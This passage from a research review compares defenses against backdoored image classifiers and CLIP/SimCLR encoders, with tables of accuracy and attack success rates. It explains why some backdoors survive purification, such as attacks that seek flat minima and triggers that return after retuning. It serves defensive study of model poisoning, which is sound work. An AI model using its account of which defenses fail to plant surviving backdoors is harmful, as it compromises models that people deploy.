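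D3's measured results are nevertheless strong. The table gives clean accuracy / ASR in percent. The CIFAR-10 models were trained at a 10% poisoning rate. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutional layers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, after D3 | Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B-16, before D3 | Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B-16, after D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.77 / 0.74 | 73.96 / 99.79 | 71.64 / 0.29 |
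| Blended | 92.29 / 0.22 | 75.28 / 99.93 | 73.13 / 4.48 |
| WaNet | 93.31 / 0.04 | 62.68 / 99.61 | 60.92 / 0.98 |
| SSBA | 91.85 / 0.81 | 76.37 / 99.27 | 73.68 / 0.01 |
| LF | 92.37 / 1.31 | 59.72 / 3.81 | 57.03 / 0.21 |
| Input-aware | 92.96 / 0.06 | 63.86 / 99.90 | 61.11 / 0.61 |

D3 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy by 1.8 to 2.8 points. The LF result is weak evidence because that backdoor hardly worked even before the defense. Plain fine-tuning had already reduced the transformer's ASR to 5.89% for *BadNets* and 18.56% for *Blended*, so the distance term accounts for only the remaining reduction. The choice of distance measure made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the ASR stayed below 5% for all six attacks with two other measures.

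### Which layers have to move?

Which layer a defense moves may hardly matter for suppressing a trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* also reports experiments that reward distance in only one layer of a PreAct-ResNet18 at a time, covering ten of its eighteen layers. D3 suppressed the backdoors whichever of these layers it moved, even the first, which has only 1,728 weights. Moving one of the three deepest layers preserved clean accuracy best, and moving one of the middle layers preserved it worst. If the trigger's signal has to pass through every layer to reach the output, that would explain why a defense can interrupt it at any of them.

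Preventing fast relearning may require more than disabling the trigger. Suppose the trigger's effect is the product pq, where p is the strength of the detector in the earlier layers and q is the strength of its connection in the final layer. The backdoored model has p = q = 1, and the trigger works when pq exceeds 0.5. When an attacker retrains the model to increase pq, the gradient of pq is p with respect to q and q with respect to p.

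| After purification | Training time until the trigger works again |
|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 0 | 0.44 |
| p = 0, q = 1 | 0.44 |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.1 | 1.96 |

The recovery times assume that each weight changes at a rate equal to its gradient. In the first two cases, the intact half gives the missing half a strong gradient, so the backdoor returns quickly. In the third, both halves are weak, and recovery takes more than four times as long even though neither is completely gone. A defense that changes only one layer could therefore suppress the trigger completely and still leave the backdoor easy to restore by retuning.

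FST's results and its high backdoor existence coefficient both fit the first case. A final-layer defense could do better by making q strongly negative, but FST's penalty applies to all 5,120 weights in the layer and can't target only the ones that carry the trigger. D3's default settings also reward distance in the final layer, so it probably has a similar weakness unless the other layers change enough during training.

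PAM, which resists retuning much better, takes its probe step across all layers. But it also trains on reconstructed triggers, so the comparison doesn't show that moving every layer causes the improvement. Researchers could get a cleaner comparison by retuning the models from D3's single-layer experiments alongside a model that has moved the same total distance across all layers. If only the all-layer model resisted relearning, resistance would depend on where the weights move as well as how far.

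## How the defenses hold up against other attacks and datasets

Most of the scores for these defenses come from the researchers who developed them, and each team chose its own attacks, networks and amount of clean data. Peng and colleagues ran a broader comparison to evaluate their own defense, TSC. They gave every defense clean images equal to 5% of the training set and counted a defense as successful if the ASR ended below 15%. Their eleven attacks include Narcissus, which keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images, and SBL and SAPA, which seek flat minima.

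### Six defenses on the same models

The table counts successes over combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with rates from 0.5% to 10%. It leaves out one combination per dataset in which the attack failed even without a defense. Clean accuracy is the mean percentage over the same combinations. The networks are a PreAct-ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet100.

| Defense | CIFAR-10: successes out of 35 | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet100: successes out of 21 | ImageNet100: clean accuracy |
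|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode connectivity repair | 5 | 92.8 | 1 | 84.6 |
| ANP | 20 | 86.6 | 3 | 77.9 |
| FT-SAM | 20 | 92.8 | 5 | 83.6 |
| I-BAU | 19 | 89.3 | 8 | 72.2 |
| SAU | 31 | 90.1 | 19 | 74.2 |
| TSC | 35 | 90.6 | 21 | 78.8 |

Models trained without poisoned data reach 93.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on ImageNet100. Mode connectivity repair and FT-SAM keep accuracy close to those values but often leave the trigger working, especially on ImageNet100. SAU and TSC stop nearly every attack but lose more accuracy.

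*Blended* was among the hardest attacks to remove at a low poisoning rate. The next table gives clean accuracy / ASR in percent when 1% of the training images are poisoned.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, Blended | CIFAR-10, BadNets | ImageNet100, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.76 / 94.88 | 93.14 / 74.73 | 84.90 / 98.04 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 93.62 / 93.10 | 92.90 / 18.06 | 85.04 / 97.58 |
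| ANP | 89.69 / 60.52 | 85.82 / 0.04 | 84.54 / 97.70 |
| FT-SAM | 93.00 / 49.36 | 92.39 / 1.57 | 83.86 / 82.00 |
| I-BAU | 89.62 / 25.74 | 87.80 / 2.29 | 73.10 / 61.25 |
| SAU | 90.02 / 36.16 | 65.38 / 2.06 | 69.24 / 0.53 |
| TSC | 91.12 / 12.46 | 90.71 / 1.26 | 75.88 / 6.35 |

On ImageNet100, only SAU and TSC stopped *Blended*. TSC lost nine points of clean accuracy doing so and SAU lost almost sixteen.

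TSC's perfect record depends on the ASR limit used to define success. Its highest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 14.48%, against Narcissus. With a limit of 10%, TSC and SAU would tie at 30 successes out of 35, and with a limit of 5%, SAU would lead by 26 to 19. SAU would also lead on ImageNet100 at 5%, by 18 to 14. SAU tends to push the ASR lower than TSC does, but when it fails, the ASR can remain high.

The comparison may also favor TSC because its developers ran the tests. They chose TSC's default settings by testing CIFAR-10 models against the same attacks used in the comparison, which a real defender couldn't do. The ImageNet100 results are better evidence because TSC kept its CIFAR-10 settings on that dataset.

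The other defenses' results also depend on settings. Against *BadNets* at a 1% poisoning rate, Peng and colleagues' ANP model had 85.82% clean accuracy and a 0.04% ASR. In the supplement to their D3 paper, Wei and colleagues report 92.93% clean accuracy and a 9.61% ASR for ANP at the same rate, apparently also on CIFAR-10. They had raised ANP's pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 because it worked better in their tests. They also warn that *Blended* is harder to remove when the overlay is stronger, which is why their FT-SAM results differ from those in the paper that introduced FT-SAM. Scores for *Blended* from different papers may therefore come from attacks of different strengths.

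Peng and colleagues' comparison didn't include D3. In Wei and colleagues' own comparison, D3 performed about as well as SAU. On a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the mean ASR over seven attacks was 2.98% for D3, 3.22% for SAU and 9.71% for FT-SAM, with clean accuracies of 88.0%, 86.9% and 90.8%. On GTSRB, D3 and SAU both had a mean ASR below 0.3%, compared with 18.4% for FT-SAM. Against attacks with a different target for each class, D3 reduced the mean ASR from 81.3% to 1.1%. Most of these tests used 10% poisoning, though, and the defenses in Peng and colleagues' comparison differed most at lower rates.

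### When clean accuracy collapses

SAU's clean accuracy of 65.38% against *BadNets* looks like an occasional failure. Its clean accuracy was at least 85% in Peng and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 tests. Wei and colleagues report that SAU reached 90.85% against *BadNets* at the same poisoning rate, with an ASR of 1.28%, so the attack doesn't reliably cause the drop in accuracy.

The breakdowns on GTSRB were worse. SAU's clean accuracy fell to 10.30% against BadNets at 1% poisoning and to 6.32% against SSBA at 5%. I-BAU's fell to 14.43% against BadNets at 5% and to 6.12% against SSBA at 5%. The ASR was 0.00% in all four cases, but that alone doesn't show that the defenses worked, because a network that gives every image the same wrong label also has an ASR of zero, provided that label isn't the attacker's target.

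Peng and colleagues blame SAU's aggressive unlearning and the lack of a guarantee that its training will converge. Their explanation is plausible because SAU's loss doesn't favor the correct label, but they didn't test it. I-BAU broke down in the same way, even though it trains on the correct labels. Both methods train against a changing set of artificial attacks, which may be the more important cause.

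A defender can easily detect a collapse by measuring clean accuracy on a few held-out images, then run the defense again with other settings. This check doesn't reveal a surviving backdoor. In the *Blended* test on CIFAR-10, for example, SAU's model kept 90% clean accuracy but still had an ASR of 36%.

On ImageNet100, however, SAU lowered clean accuracy every time. Clean accuracy after the defense ranged from 67.4% to 78.5% across the attacks, and even a never-poisoned model fell from 84.3% to 76.9%. Because the loss is so consistent, running the defense again is unlikely to recover it.

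### Attacks that seek flat minima

An ordinary backdoor attack only needs the trigger to work at the final trained weights. SBL and SAPA are designed to find weights that can change somewhat without disabling the trigger. If a backdoor survives because purification stops too close to W0, these attacks should make purification harder, since a defense has to move the model further before the trigger fails.

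In the toy model, a defense that lowers b from 1 to 0.4 disables the trigger. If the attacker instead produces a model with b = 3, the same reduction leaves b at 2.4, and the trigger still works. Both models have the same clean accuracy before the defense, so the defender can't tell from clean images that the second needs a much larger reduction.

SBL is the better test of this prediction because Peng and colleagues used it with the same triggers as *BadNets* and *Blended*. Each cell below gives the percentage ASR after purification on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 10%, 5% and 1%.

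| Defense | BadNets | BadNets trigger with SBL |
|---|---|---|
| Mode connectivity repair | 2.01 / 7.62 / 18.06 | 70.99 / 91.82 / 86.11 |
| ANP | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 51.63 / 81.48 |
| FT-SAM | 1.63 / 3.50 / 1.57 | 89.13 / 60.03 / 59.58 |
| I-BAU | 2.40 / 0.92 / 2.29 | 17.09 / 27.06 / 2.00 |
| SAU | 1.08 / 1.74 / 2.06 | 1.52 / 0.60 / 1.01 |
| TSC | 1.16 / 1.90 / 1.26 | 0.21 / 1.12 / 1.93 |

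FT-SAM easily removes an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor but leaves an ASR of 60% to 89% when the attacker plants the same trigger with SBL. This fits the landscape account, because FT-SAM looks for a flat minimum on clean images and may barely move the model if the region around W0 is already flat. SAU and TSC don't depend on the clean loss to push the model away from W0. SAU searches directly for inputs that still mislead the model, and TSC mixes in a reordered copy of the network.

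Against SAPA, FT-SAM left an ASR of 79.80% at 1% poisoning and 82.02% at 0.5%. SAU left at most 3.3% and TSC at most 7.5% at any poisoning rate. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion defense, also kept the ASR at or below 2.51%. A wide flat region evidently doesn't protect a backdoor from a defense that finds a good approximation of the trigger.

Flatness can't be the only factor, because FT-SAM reduced SAPA's ASR to 8.40% at 5% poisoning. SBL and SAPA also differ from ordinary attacks in other ways, and Peng and colleagues didn't measure how far each backdoored model's weights can move before the trigger stops working. The landscape account would have much stronger support if they had found that FT-SAM fails only when the region where the trigger works is wide.

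SBL with the *Blended* trigger was hard even for SAU, which left an ASR of 16.31% on CIFAR-10 and 39.29% on ImageNet100 at 1% poisoning. TSC left 6.70% and 8.87%. (Peng and colleagues also tested these attacks on GTSRB, but their table gives identical values for I-BAU and SAU in all six rows, probably because of a copying error.)

The attack that Peng and colleagues designed against TSC also failed beyond CIFAR-10. Its attack success rate was at most 9.61% on ImageNet100 and at most 6.13% on the encoders they tested. Attackers with no stake in TSC might find a stronger attack.

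### Encoders trained without labels

Many users start from an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of features, and add their own small classifier. SimCLR trains an encoder without labels by making it give similar features to two distorted versions of the same picture. CLIP trains an image encoder to match pictures with their captions. If an attacker plants a backdoor in the encoder, every classifier built on it inherits the backdoor.

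TSC and mode connectivity repair can purify an encoder directly. The table gives clean accuracy / ASR in percent for BadEncoder, an attack on encoders. For the SimCLR rows, Peng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features. In the CLIP rows, the model picks the label whose text best matches the image, without further training.

| Encoder and test images | No defense | Mode connectivity repair | TSC |
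|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, tested on STL10 (objects) | 76.74 / 99.65 | 74.93 / 7.92 | 71.11 / 4.44 |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN (house numbers) | 63.12 / 98.71 | 57.35 / 65.58 | 64.13 / 10.26 |
| SimCLR on ImageNet, tested on SVHN | 72.64 / 99.21 | 71.27 / 34.15 | 66.44 / 3.64 |
| CLIP, tested on STL10 | 94.06 / 99.86 | 91.51 / 99.85 | 90.25 / 0.88 |
| CLIP, tested on CIFAR-10 | 69.95 / 99.39 | 62.51 / 99.10 | 41.59 / 1.28 |
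| CLIP, tested on VOC 2007 (everyday scenes) | 71.22 / 99.92 | 70.09 / 99.12 | 75.08 / 1.45 |

TSC suppressed the backdoor every time, but its effect on clean accuracy varied widely. On CLIP, accuracy rose by 4 points for VOC 2007 and fell by 28 points for CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues attribute this difference to the clean data they used to purify CLIP. The data came from MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 captioned photographs that are more like the photographs in VOC 2007 than the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10.

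This points to a general limit of defenses that use only clean images. TSC doesn't protect features that the model doesn't need to classify those images, whether they detect a trigger or help to recognize a blurry frog. People may apply a model like CLIP to almost anything, so a defender would need very varied clean data to remove the backdoor without losing useful abilities.

For SimCLR, SSL-Cleanse, a defense designed for encoders, is an alternative to TSC. It kept BadEncoder's ASR at or below 8% with similar clean accuracy. I-BAU and SAU, which need labels, did much worse. Peng and colleagues applied them to the encoder and its classifier together, using 5% of the final task's training images. On STL10 with the CIFAR-10 encoder, clean accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1% with I-BAU and to 21.5% with SAU. The small labeled set may have contributed to these losses, because TSC used a different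 kind of clean data.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues present LMR, a method that tries to identify the attacker's target class and then makes it harder for the classifier to assign any image to that class.

To find the backdoor's target class, LMR trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is near random guessing. This weakens the ordinary features more than the backdoor, so the class the damaged model favors is probably the target. Yang and colleagues report that the method identified the right class in every test.

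LMR then trains the original model on clean images from the other classes. If z_c is the score for the suspected class, the main penalty is

max(0, z_c − highest other score + m), with m = 3 by default.

Suppose a frog image scores 8 for frog and 6 for airplane, the suspected class. The penalty is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, and it is zero once the airplane score is at least 3 below the frog score. Finally, LMR removes the final-layer inputs whose weights for the suspected class changed most, then fine-tunes the model to restore its accuracy on that class.

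A margin on clean images doesn't guarantee safety by itself. If the trigger adds 10 to the airplane score, a margin of 3 won't stop it, so training also has to weaken the trigger's effect. Larger margins did help in practice. On a ResNet-18 with a *BadNets* backdoor, this penalty alone left an ASR of 69.6% with a margin of 1 and 4.8% with a margin of 10. Adding a second penalty, which requires the correct class to score higher than every other class, reduced the ASR to 0.7%.

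With 1% clean data, LMR reduced the mean ASR of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The claim that 0.1% clean data is enough is based on a narrower experiment, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two attacks, BadNets and LIRA. In that experiment, LMR reduced the ASR to about 0.5% even with ten clean images (0.02%), though clean accuracy was higher with more images.

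The evidence on vision transformers is one *BadNets* test on ImageNet. LMR reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 0.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.6%. Yang and colleagues used 0.6% clean data in those experiments, so the result doesn't support the 0.1% claim for transformers. The test also seems to use only a small subset of ImageNet, because the published percentages fit a test set of 1,200 images with 100 in the target class, and 94.3% would be remarkably high for a standard transformer on all 1,000 classes.

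LMR also works on *conditional backdoors*, which stay dormant until the user compresses the model. In one example, pruning half of the network raised the ASR from 0.4% to 99.99%. With LMR, the ASR after pruning was 1.5%. These backdoors resemble superficial purification because, in both, the ASR is low until the weights change. The result shows that LMR can keep a backdoor from returning after pruning, but pruning a model is different from training it on poisoned images.

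Yang and colleagues say that LMR prevents a backdoor from returning during later training. Their main experiments support this only for LMR's own fine-tuning on clean images, not for retuning on poisoned ones. They compare LMR with I-BAU and several pruning methods, but not with PAM, SAU, FT-SAM or TSC. LMR also prunes only the final layer, so it may leave a trigger detector intact, as FST seems to, and an attacker could reconnect it.

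### Which defense has passed which test

FST's results showed that a low ASR right after purification does not reliably predict how a model will respond to retuning. The same caution applies to D3's success against the Refool attack. Wei and colleagues used D3 to reduce Refool's ASR to below 2% at every poisoning rate they tried, but Refool is also the attack that came back most strongly after exact purification.

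The table combines these results with those of the earlier retuning tests. A dash marks a combination that the results described so far don't cover, though it may have been tested elsewhere.

| Defense | Low ASR against ordinary attacks | Low ASR against flat-minimum attacks | Attack designed against the defense | Retuning with poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode connectivity repair | rarely | no | passed, with two separately trained models | – |
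| ANP | mixed | rarely | – | mostly failed |
| FT-SAM | mixed | rarely | – | mostly failed |
| I-BAU | mixed | rarely | – | mostly failed |
| FST | yes, on four attacks | – | – | failed |
| BTI-DBF | yes, on four attacks | – | – | mostly failed |
| PAM | mostly | – | – | passed in Min and colleagues' tests, mixed in an independent one |
| SAU | mostly | mostly | – | failed on BadNets |
| TSC | yes | yes | passed | – |
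| D3 | yes, in its developers' tests | – | developers report success against attacks on fine-tuning defenses | – |
| LMR | yes, in its developers' tests | – | – | – |

TSC and PAM each have the best record on different tests. Peng and colleagues tested TSC without retuning, and the many additional tests in the D3 supplement also involved no retuning. PAM has no results here against SBL or SAPA. PAM's probe covers only a fixed distance towards W0, so a backdoor that keeps working over a wider region could be a serious problem for it.

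Retuning a model purified with TSC would be especially informative, because TSC's second curve moves the model back towards the backdoored one, perhaps close enough for it to relearn the backdoor quickly. The never-poisoned models that Peng and colleagues treated with TSC could serve as the control.
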